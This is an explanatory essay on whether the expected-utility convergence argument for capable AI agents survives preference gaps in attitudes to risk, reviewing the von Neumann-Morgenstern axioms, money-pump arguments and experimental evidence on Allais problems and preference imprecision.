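# Does expected-utility convergence hold for agents with indeterminate risk preferences?

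## What is claimed, and what is an unsettled attitude to risk?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. According to the theory, a rational agent assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four fairly simple rules will choose this way, even if they never do the calculation.

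Some writers on artificial intelligence later used this theorem to argue for the convergence claim, which is that sufficiently capable agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers, whatever they want. They argued that agents that break the rules can be exploited, and that a sufficiently capable agent will remove any such weakness. Agents with an unsettled attitude to risk are a difficult case for this claim because, when choosing between a safe sum and a larger but uncertain one, they may neither prefer one nor find the two equally good, which the rules do not allow.

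### Lotteries, utility and the four axioms

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The outcomes need not involve money. Leaving home without an umbrella, for example, is a lottery with perhaps a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome.

Preferences are comparisons between lotteries. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold.

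A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of $100, a 20 per cent chance of $200 and a 30 per cent chance of $300. If an agent's utility is the number of dollars, the lottery's expected utility is 180, so the agent finds it exactly as good as a sure $180, which is called its certainty equivalent. If the agent's utility is instead the square root of the number of dollars, the expected utility is about 13.02. That is the utility of roughly $170, which is therefore the certainty equivalent for this agent.

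In a common modern wording, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C. Here pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

1. **Completeness.** A ≽ B or B ≽ A. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A good enough chance of the best of the three is worth some risk of the worst, and a poor enough chance is not.
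4. **Independence.** For any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

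An outline of the proof shows where it relies on completeness. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity allow the agent to rank them from worst to best. Give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any outcome x in between, consider lotteries that pay the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. The agent prefers the lottery to x when that probability is near 1, and prefers x when it is near 0. The agent is indifferent at a single tipping point in between, and that probability becomes u(x). Independence then allows every outcome in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble between best and worst. This reduces the lottery to one overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility. However, the tipping point is sure to be a single probability only if the agent can compare x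 with every one of those gambles, and without completeness it may be a range of probabilities.

People have doubted completeness since the theorem was introduced. The economists Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern allowing that it might be more realistic to admit people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable. They also quote Robert Aumann, who in 1962 judged completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann thought that completeness, like other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life, but he found this one hard to accept even as an ideal.

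### The convergence claim

A theorem about preferences supports a prediction about behaviour only if there is some reason why agents should come to satisfy its axioms. The usual reason is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than it could have been for certain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of an academic who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. In a good money-pump argument, the victim must also know in advance which trades are coming, because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a fault in your preferences.

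The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improvement leads AI systems to converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's work in microeconomics. According to Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, markets and natural selection both push agents towards rationality because competitors profit from each other's mistakes, but this pressure only affects mistakes that somebody is currently exploiting. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would consider every possible vulnerability and remove each one unless the repair took too many resources. In the limit, he argues, this process produces a rational economic agent.

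Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gave the argument its most widely read form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argued that if an agent does not visibly pursue "dominated strategies", which do worse than some available alternative by the agent's own standards, observers will be able to describe it as having probabilities and a utility function. He qualified this claim more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He wrote that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, that his demonstrations are not proofs, and that expected utility is an "interim answer" about what advanced machines will look like by default.

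Stripped down, the argument runs as follows.

1. If an agent's preferences break any of the four axioms, some series of trades will leave it with a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not fall into such losses.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will satisfy all four axioms.
4. By the theorem, agents that satisfy all four axioms behave as if they maximise expected utility.
5. So sufficiently capable agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

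Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument this way in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and goes on to reject it. He calls the first premise Exploitability and the second Avoidance, and adds a third, Informativeness, the claim that knowing a system maximises expected utility would help predict its behaviour. How well these premises hold for real AI systems is a separate question from whether the argument works for agents with unsettled attitudes to risk. The first premise matters most for the question about risk, and it is really four premises, because each axiom needs its own money pump.

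Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expected self-improving systems to write their goals down as explicit utility functions. Bales uses the weaker "as if" claim that a utility function would describe the system's choices, whatever goes on inside it, because that is enough for prediction.

Defenders sometimes reply that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the wrong theorem to criticize. A reader's review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes this complaint, and Yudkowsky himself named Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. But Wald's theorem does not help here because, as Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, it starts from preferences that are already complete and transitive. Thornley also distinguishes the claim that rational agents ought to satisfy the axioms, which philosophers such as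 Gustafsson use money pumps to defend, from the convergence claim that capable artificial agents will satisfy them.

### Two meanings of risk attitude

An agent's risk attitude is how it trades a better average result against a wider spread of results. This attitude can have two different sources, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but will risk a guaranteed cup only for the chance of a very large gain. Both choose one cup for sure over a coin toss between two cups and none. The drinker with the low tolerance does so because of how much extra coffee is worth to them, and the other because of how much weight they put on the bad result.

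Economists describe the low-tolerance drinker with a curved utility function, one that rises ever more slowly as the amount grows. The square root is an example. For the other drinker they need a second ingredient, a function r that turns probabilities into weights. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, a lottery that pays a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise has the value

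u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², each improvement over the worst outcome gets less weight than its probability, so the agent is cautious in the second sense.

The two kinds of caution can give the same value for one gamble and different values for another. For a coin toss between $100 and nothing, an expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility computes 0.5 × 10 = 5, the utility of $25. An agent that values every dollar equally but weights probabilities by p² computes 0.25 × 100, which is also $25. If the toss is instead between $100 and $200, the square-root agent values it at about $146, because the square root curves less at higher sums. The weighting agent still counts only a quarter of the $100 improvement over the worst outcome, so it values the toss at $125.

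This difference matters a lot for the convergence claim. The square-root agent dislikes risk but satisfies all four axioms. Weighting probabilities leads to some preferences that violate the independence axiom, so no utility function can reproduce them by averaging.

Ordinary risk aversion is no objection to the convergence claim, because expected utility theory can represent it by the curve of the utility function. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down an even bet to lose $100 or win $110, at every level of wealth, must also turn down an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. This is a good reason to doubt that curved utility explains all the caution people show over small stakes, but it doesn't show that a cautious agent cannot maximise expected utility. An agent whose degree of risk aversion is unsettled is a harder case for the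 theory.

### An agent with two utility functions

Imagine an agent with two utility functions for money, x and the square root of x, and no view about which of them is right. It finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when both functions give it at least as high an expected utility. (This is the simplest case of a multi-utility representation, in which a set of functions takes the place of one.)

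Offer this agent the coin toss for $100 or nothing. By the function x, the toss has an expected utility of 50 and is worth a sure $50. By the square root it has an expected utility of 5 and is worth a sure $25. What the agent prefers depends on the sure sum on the other side:

| Sure sum | Utility by x (toss: 50) | Utility by √x (toss: 5) | The agent's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20 | 4.47 | the toss |
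| $30 | 30 | 5.48 | none |
| $31 | 31 | 5.57 | none |
| $60 | 60 | 7.75 | the sure sum |

The agent prefers the toss to any sum up to $25, and prefers any sum of $50 or more to the toss. Between those amounts, the two functions rank the options differently and the agent has a preference gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Its preferences therefore violate completeness. They still satisfy transitivity and independence, because each function's ranking satisfies both, and so do the preferences that the two rankings share.

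To give $30 a utility, the proof of the theorem requires a single chance of winning $100 that the agent finds exactly as good as $30. That chance is 30 per cent by the function x and about 55 per cent by the square root. Every chance in between falls in a gap in the agent's preferences, so the proof has no single number to assign as the utility of $30.

Karni and Vierø use the width of such a band to measure how incomplete an agent's attitude to risk is. They take the lowest sum above which the agent always prefers the money and subtract the highest sum below which it always prefers the lottery. For the coin toss, the width is $50 − $25 = $25, a quarter of the difference between the two prizes. They use a separate, similar measure for beliefs, because an agent may also be unsure how likely an event is. Here the agent knows the coin is fair, so the whole gap comes from its attitude to risk.

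An unsettled weighting of probabilities can produce the same gap. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally but has not decided between r(p) = p and r(p) = p². The first weighting values the toss at $50 and the second at $25, so this agent too has no preference between the toss and a sure amount between those values. An indeterminate risk attitude, then, is one that no single utility function or probability weighting captures, because the agent has not settled on one.

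### Why a gap is not indifference

An agent with no preference between $30 and the toss is not indifferent between them, so its preferences are incomplete. If it were indifferent, then raising the sure sum to $31 would make it prefer the sure sum to the toss, by transitivity, because it prefers $31 to $30. But it still has no preference, because the toss is better than $31 by one function and worse by the other.

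Improving the toss may not produce a preference either. With the sure sum at $30, the prize can rise from $100 to any amount below $120 and the agent still has no preference. The agent forms one only when the improvement is large enough to make the two functions agree.

Thornley applies the same test to a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone with no preference between the two may well still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. But if a dollar is added to one of two identical pots of ten dollars, the choice is obvious. Gustafsson builds the test into his definition of a gap. If the slightest worsening of either option would settle the comparison, he treats the pair as indifference. He argues that the completeness axiom would have no practical content unless gaps and indifference differed in practice.

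An agent with a gap in its preferences must still choose when offered the $30 or the toss. It may take either one, or roll a die to decide, but the gap remains. Thornley argues that having to choose does not amount to having a preference, and that even an agent that picks each option half the time has not shown that it is indifferent.

### Unsettled, unknown, noisy or changing

Several other conditions look like an indeterminate attitude from outside but leave expected utility theory largely intact. One is a definite attitude that the agent, or an observer, does not know. Philosophers who read all apparent gaps this way hold that one option is better or the two are equal, and that the difficulty lies in finding out which. An agent that does not know its own attitude can treat its values as one more uncertain fact. Suppose it thinks x and the square root of x equally likely to be its true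 utility function, and scales both to run from 0 at nothing to 1 at $100. Averaging the two gives the coin toss a certainty equivalent of about $38.20. A different scaling would give a different figure, but there would always be a single figure, and the agent would prefer any sure amount a dollar above it to the coin toss. The agent therefore has no gap in its preferences, because it maximises the expectation of a third utility function that blends the other two.

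An observer with little evidence can be in the same position. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who funds every treatment costing less than $500,000 per life saved, refuses every treatment costing more than $600,000, and never encounters one in between. These choices are consistent with valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. The observer can't tell from them whether the administrator has a settled value, because the cases that would reveal one never came up.

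The other accounts of gaps differ over why neither option is better. On one, "better" is vague, as "bald" is. On another, some options cannot be compared. On a third, associated with the philosopher Ruth Chang, two options can be "on a par", which is a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. The choice among these accounts hardly matters here, because on any of them a small improvement to one option can still leave neither better. Further thought may not remove the gap, because an agent may lack the experience that would settle how much weight to give a risk, and reflection cannot supply that experience. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, similarly distinguishes beliefs that are indeterminate from those that are only imprecise.

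Noisy choices and changes of attitude are both different from an unsettled attitude to risk. An agent may have a settled certainty equivalent of $38 for the toss but sometimes misjudge it, taking the toss over $40 on one occasion and $35 over the toss on another. Its choices scatter around a definite value, which enough repetitions would reveal. An agent's attitude may also change over time. If its utility function is x on Monday and the square root of x on Tuesday, it will refuse $30 for the toss on Monday and accept it on Tuesday, while satisfying all four axioms within each day.

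Choices alone do not easily separate these cases. If an agent with a gap in its preferences has to choose repeatedly, it may give much the same mixture of answers as an agent that makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forcing a fully rational agent to choose between options it cannot compare can make it look like one with limited rationality. Most data on human preferences, including the data developers use to align AI systems with human values, come from questions that do not let people answer "I cannot compare these".

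## How do people choose in Allais problems?

The best-known evidence that people do not maximise expected utility comes from two problems Maurice Allais published in 1953. Each consists of two choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Expected utility theory implies that anyone who prefers the safer lottery in one choice should prefer it in the other, but many people switch. Switching violates the independence axiom, and the convergence claim requires both independence and completeness. It is less clear whether people who switch have a definite attitude to risk that the theory leaves out, have no definite attitude, or tend to make mistakes.

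### The two problems

Allais stated his problems in francs. These are the versions that later experimenters made standard:

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, first choice | $1 million for sure | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Common consequence, second choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
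| Common ratio, first choice | 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Common ratio, second choice | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |

In the common-consequence problem, both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. In the second choice, this becomes an 89 per cent chance of nothing. In the common-ratio problem, the second choice cuts both chances of winning to a quarter. The Allais pattern is to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second.

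The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the common-ratio version famous in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They gave 95 people both choices, with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. In the first choice, 80 per cent took the sure 3,000. In the second, 65 per cent took the 20 per cent chance of 4,000, so at least 45 per cent must have switched from the safer option to the riskier one. The raw data have not survived, so the exact split between the four possible pairs of answers can't be recovered.

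### Why no utility function fits

Take the common-ratio problem and set the utility of nothing at 0. If a person who maximises expected utility prefers the sure 3,000, then

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

If the same person prefers the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 in the second choice, then

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides of the second line by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line.

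The common-consequence problem leads to a similar contradiction. Preferring the sure million means that

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). But preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m).

Neither proof assumes anything about the shape of u, so a more steeply curved utility function doesn't reconcile the choices with expected utility. Someone who is very averse to risk should take the safer option both times, and someone who is less averse should take the riskier option both times. The only exception is someone exactly indifferent in both choices, who can pick either option each time without contradiction.

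The usual choices in both problems conflict with the independence axiom in particular. In the common-ratio problem, each option in the second choice is a 25 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, and otherwise nothing. In the common-consequence problem, both options in the first choice give an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. In the remaining 11 per cent of cases, the safer option pays $1 million and the riskier one gives a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Under the axiom, changing the outcome in the other 89 per cent of cases should not affect which option people prefer, because it changes both options in the same way.

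### When the pattern appears, vanishes and reverses

Two reviews by the same three economists show how much the result depends on the design of the experiment. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) covers experiments on the common-consequence problem, and *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) covers experiments on the common-ratio problem. Both use the original data to compare how many people showed the Allais pattern with how many showed its reverse, choosing the riskier option first and the safer one second.

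| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental designs | 81 | 143 |
| Observations | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Allais pattern more common | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| No clear difference | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Reverse pattern more common | 19.8% | 10.5% |

These are percentages of designs, not of people. A design can fall in the row for the Allais pattern even if nearly all its participants obey the axiom. In one laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller, 75 of 79 students answered the common-consequence problem consistently with expected utility. The other four showed the Allais pattern, which was enough for a statistically significant effect.

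Huck and Müller also separate the effect of prize size from the effect of paying the prizes for real. In their sample of the Dutch population, 34 per cent showed the Allais pattern when the prizes were imaginary millions. When the top prize was about $28, the figure was 15 per cent for imaginary money and 19 per cent for real money. The fall seems to come mainly from the smaller prizes, since paying people made little difference. Experimenters who offer millions never pay them, so readers of the literature as a whole can easily confuse the two effects.

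How the options are described also has a large effect. The economist John Conlisk gave one group Allais's common-consequence problem in its usual form, and 44 per cent showed the Allais pattern while 7 per cent showed the reverse. He gave another group the same lotteries broken into three steps, and only 11 per cent showed the Allais pattern while 17 per cent showed the reverse. The prizes and overall probabilities were the same, so an agent that cared only about those would have chosen the same way in both versions. For the common-ratio problem, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that describing options as simple lotteries instead of compound ones raises the share of people showing the pattern by about 21 percentage points.

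They also found that the pattern becomes more common as the ratio gets smaller. Allais's own common-ratio problem divided the chances by a hundred, comparing a 1 per cent chance of 100 million francs with a 0.98 per cent chance of 500 million. The estimated share showing the pattern is about 13 percentage points higher at a ratio of 0.01 than at 0.25, the median in the literature. Experimenters also see the pattern more often when the middle prize is close to the top one.

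An experimenter can reverse the pattern by changing how the riskier option divides up probability. In Allais's common-consequence problem, the riskier option replaces an 11 per cent chance of the middle prize with a 10 per cent chance of the top prize and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. *The reverse Allais paradox* (Blavatskyy 2013) split the probability evenly instead. The first choice was roughly between $14 for sure and a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of $34, a 50 per cent chance of $14 and a 25 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between a 50 per cent chance of $14 and a 25 per cent chance of $34. Of 70 people, 44 per cent took the riskier option first and the safer one second, while only 4 per cent showed the Allais pattern.

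These reversals are hard to explain by a simple liking for certainty, the usual explanation of the Allais pattern. Someone who likes certainty for its own sake should find the safer option most attractive when it is certain, but these people rejected it when it was certain and chose it when it was a gamble.

Even where the usual pattern appears, people may be avoiding the risk of receiving nothing rather than seeking certainty. In Allais's problem, the sure million is also the only option that cannot leave the chooser with nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) ran experiments to separate the two motives, and found support for an aversion to receiving nothing and little or no evidence for a special attraction to certainty.

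According to *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences*, the common-ratio effect may largely come from asking people to choose between two options at a time. When people ranked the options instead, their rankings differed systematically from their choices but still departed from expected utility in other ways.

The Allais pattern is still real, but experimenters can make it much more or less common by changing features that expected utility theory treats as irrelevant.

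### A real preference or an effect of noise?

People often answer the same question differently when asked it again, and this inconsistency can produce a common-ratio effect even if everyone maximises expected utility. The economist Graham Loomes drew attention to the problem in 2005. Suppose a person slightly misjudges the value of each lottery, and so picks the worse one more often when the two are close in expected utility. Cutting both chances of winning to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. If the misjudgements stay the same size, the person will pick the worse lottery more often in the second choice.

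The effect can be large. Under the logistic model, a standard model of error, a person who prefers the safer option and chooses it 80 per cent of the time in the first choice will choose it only about 59 per cent of the time in the second. If the errors are independent, the Allais pattern will appear in about 33 per cent of pairs of answers and its reverse in about 12 per cent. An experimenter who compared those two figures would see a clear common-ratio effect, even though the person's underlying preference never changed.

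McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people for valuations. In the standard common-ratio problem, they would first ask what sure sum is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. They would then ask what prize, won with a 25 per cent chance, is exactly as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser should give the same answer both times, because in each case the utility of that amount is 0.8 × u(4,000). Someone with a real common-ratio preference should give a higher answer the second time. Random errors will make the answers vary, but under the team's assumptions they should not make either answer higher on average.

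Among 900 online participants, the team found no systematic common-ratio preference. But individuals differed, and those whose valuations showed the preference were also more likely to show the Allais pattern in their choices. The valuations therefore seem to have measured real individual differences that cancelled out on average.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that noise can bias valuations too. A person's utility function determines how errors in judging utility translate into errors in money. If that function is curved, upward and downward errors of equal size in utility become unequal in money, so they do not cancel and the average valuation changes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable noise and risk aversion, an expected-utility maximiser could produce any pair of average valuations.

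This is a good reason for caution about average valuations, but it doesn't by itself explain why McGranaghan and her colleagues found no effect. Suppose a person has square-root utility, so that the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth a sure 2,560, and makes errors in utility of 3 units up or down in both tasks. The average answer to the first question is then 2,569. In the second question, the prize being valued comes with only a 25 per cent chance, so the same errors count four times as much and the average answer is 2,704. Noise of this kind would create a common-ratio effect where none existed, so the errors would have to follow some other pattern to hide a real one.

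Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend applying a stricter test to choices instead of using valuations. They count a design as showing the effect only if at least half of people take the safer option in the first choice and at least half take the riskier one in the second, with a strict majority in at least one of the two. The logistic chooser above would fail this test, because errors move that person's answers towards an even split but never past it. Kahneman and Tversky's results, 80 and 65 per cent, pass. By this standard, 41 per cent of the 143 designs in the common-ratio review show the effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. In the 2024 experiments by McGranaghan and her colleagues, 10 per cent of designs show the effect and 10 per cent show its reverse.

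The stricter test still depends on what kinds of errors people make, particularly when it combines answers from different people. Suppose everyone in a group maximises expected utility, with 70 per cent preferring the safer option in both choices and 30 per cent preferring the riskier one. In the first choice, the cautious people make no mistakes, but a third of the others take the sure 3,000 by mistake. In the second, the cautious people find the options so close that they pick at random, and the others make no mistakes. Then 80 per cent take the sure 3,000 and 65 per cent take the 20 per cent chance of 4,000, exactly as in Kahneman and Tversky's results.

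Nobody has shown that their participants were like this. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test that allows for every such pattern of error will hardly ever count against expected utility. They simulated people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, in which people weight probabilities unevenly. The permissive test detected the departure from expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and their own test in 9,727.

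They also show why a search across many arbitrary designs may find the Allais pattern only rarely. They gave 3,645 different common-ratio problems to a simulated chooser with fixed prospect-theory preferences and no errors. It showed the pattern in only 383, about 10.5 per cent. In the rest, one option was usually so much better that weighting the probabilities could not change the choice. A person can therefore have a definite preference that conflicts with independence and still act like an expected-utility maximiser in most of the problems an experimenter happens to pick.

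The largest recent study, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), covers more cases than earlier ones. The researchers recruited 2,102 people online and varied the probabilities across 20 combinations. Each person valued options in four of the combinations and then made related choices. For probabilities close to the classic ones, the researchers found both of Allais's effects. Across much of the rest, they found a modest common-ratio preference, which grew as the ratio fell and disappeared at the two highest ratios. The common-consequence preference was small when the riskier option had a high chance of winning and reversed, sometimes strongly, when that chance was lower.

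This result favours Allais more than the team's 2024 paper did, at least on the common-ratio problem, but it doesn't fit the theories that economists built to explain Allais choices. Most of those theories predict both the common-ratio and common-consequence effects everywhere. The most common combination in the new data was a common-ratio preference, a reversed common-consequence preference and a liking for mixtures of a sure sum with a gamble, but it accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. By comparing repeated measurements of the same valuation, the team estimated that real differences in preference explain about half of the variation in answers and noise explains the rest.

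### What happens when people see the conflict?

Defenders of independence have often replied that Allais choices are mistakes that people would correct if someone explained the axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage, who built his theory of rational choice on a version of independence, gave the Allais answers himself when he first saw the problem. He changed one of them after rearranging the outcomes so that the part shared by both options in each choice was obvious.

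The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would do the same. In their 1974 experiment, 17 of 29 people showed the Allais pattern in the common-consequence problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports. Slovic and Tversky then gave people an argument against their choices and let them reconsider. Most did not change their minds, and some still violated the axiom after reading the case for it.

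Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people which rules, including independence, they wanted their choices to follow, and people's answers affected their pay. The same people then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them revise. Many people wanted to follow the standard axioms, and many changed their choices to fit them.

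Slovic and Tversky's participants had to decide whether to accept someone else's argument against their choices, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's had already endorsed the rule and were resolving a conflict between two of their own judgements. It isn't surprising that more of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants moved towards the axiom. However, endorsing a rule in the abstract may be easier than accepting everything that follows from it.

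An experiment by Cherry and Shogren, whose figures Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate, bears on the claim that exploitation makes people consistent. Cherry and Shogren gave people the common-consequence problem before and after a stage involving arbitrage, meaning trades that profit from inconsistent choices. The share showing the Allais pattern fell from 61 to 43 per cent in the group that faced real arbitrage, and from 56 to 38 per cent in a group where the arbitrage was only talk. A group with no arbitrage showed the pattern in 63 per cent of its answers, before and after combined. Something about the arbitrage stage apparently made people more consistent, but real arbitrage worked no better than talk, and more than a third of people in each of those two groups still showed the pattern afterwards.

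Revising a choice is some evidence that the person regards the original as a mistake, but a person with no settled attitude might revise just as readily. Someone with no preference between two options gives up nothing by switching, and an argument for consistency may be their only reason for picking either. People may also revise to please the experimenter. Sticking to an Allais choice is similarly ambiguous, because the person might have considered independence and rejected it, or might have failed to understand the argument. Revision data would be more informative if experimenters also recorded how confident people were in their choices before hearing any argument, and whether a small bonus for one option would have changed those choices.

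### Different agents, same choices

In some Allais experiments, many people make choices that no single utility function can explain without allowing for error. These experiments don't identify the cause, because agents with very different preferences could give the majority answers that Kahneman and Tversky found.

One such agent has no preference gaps and makes no mistakes, but expected utility theory excludes its settled attitude to risk. Suppose it values every unit of money equally and weights a prize that has probability p by p/(2 − p). It then values the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 at about 2,667, so it takes the sure 3,000. It values the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 at about 429 and the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at about 444, so it takes the 4,000 gamble in the second choice.

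Evidence from one of Allais's problems does not automatically carry over to the other, even for agents that weight probabilities in a settled way. An agent that weights probabilities by p², for example, can never give both of the usual answers to the common-ratio problem, because when the chances in both options fall to a quarter, their weights shrink by the same factor. The same agent can still give both of the usual answers to the common-consequence problem, for instance if $5 million is worth twice as much to it as $1 million.

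The earlier agent is undecided between the utility functions x and the square root of x. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth a sure 3,200 under the first function and 2,560 under the second, so the agent has no preference between that chance and the sure 3,000. It has none in the second choice either, because scaling down the probabilities in both options by the same factor leaves each function's ranking unchanged. If an experimenter makes the agent choose, it may take the sure 3,000 and then the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. These choices look like a violation of independence, although the agent's preferences satisfy that axiom.

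A gap alone does not explain why the Allais pattern is much more common than its reverse in the classic designs, because an agent that picked at random would show both equally often. The unsettled agent would also need some habit for dealing with gaps, such as taking a sure thing when in doubt. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) develops that habit into a full theory.

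An expected-utility maximiser who makes errors can give the same answers too. To tell these agents apart, experimenters can repeat the same choice to see how stable the answers are, or let people say they are unsure.

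## Are human attitudes to risk unsettled or only noisy?

People often give inconsistent answers to repeated questions in experiments on risky choice, not only in Allais problems, as Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note. Expected utility theory can still describe these people, with some allowance for error, if they have a settled attitude to risk and simply make mistakes, but not if they have no settled attitude. Economists have tried to find out which is true by asking people how sure they are, letting them decline to choose, and letting them leave the choice to chance.

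### What each explanation predicts

The simplest explanation for inconsistent choices is random error. If someone values a coin toss for $100 at exactly $38, and they choose between the toss and a sure sum, their mistakes should be common when the sum is near $38 and rare when it is $20 or $60. They would also have no reason to let chance decide. If they prefer a sure $45 to the toss, picking at random would leave them with the toss half the time.

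By contrast, someone with a preference gap could, for a range of sums, flip a coin or put off the decision, even at a small cost, without going against any of their preferences. The gap should also persist when the gamble is too simple to misunderstand.

If a person's attitude to risk changes with time or context, their answers should be consistent when the questions are asked one after another, but differ across days or ways of asking. If people answer inconsistently because they find gambles hard to understand, simpler descriptions should make their answers more consistent, and the same inconsistencies should appear in equally complicated tasks that involve no risk.

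All four explanations could be true of the same person, so few observations can confirm any one of them outright. It is easier to find results that one of them cannot explain.

### Asking people where they are unsure

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, asked people in Nottingham to compare a lottery with a series of rising sums of money. For each sum, people could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They then had to mark a single point at which they would switch from the lottery to the money. Only the switching point affected their pay.

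The researchers analysed answers from 79 people about 33 lotteries. On average, 87 per cent of the people who saw a lottery reported a range of sums over which they were unsure. For a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of £30 and a 60 per cent chance of £6, the average range was £6.55 wide, a little over a quarter of the difference between the prizes. In the lotteries modelled on Allais's problems, the ranges shrank from about 25 per cent of the difference between their prizes to about 15 per cent as one outcome became nearly certain.

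Reporting a range carried no penalty, but the ranges varied so regularly from lottery to lottery that people are unlikely to have invented them to please the experimenters. When 14 of the lotteries were repeated after other tasks, the average width of the ranges changed by only about half a per cent, so practice did not make people surer of their preferences.

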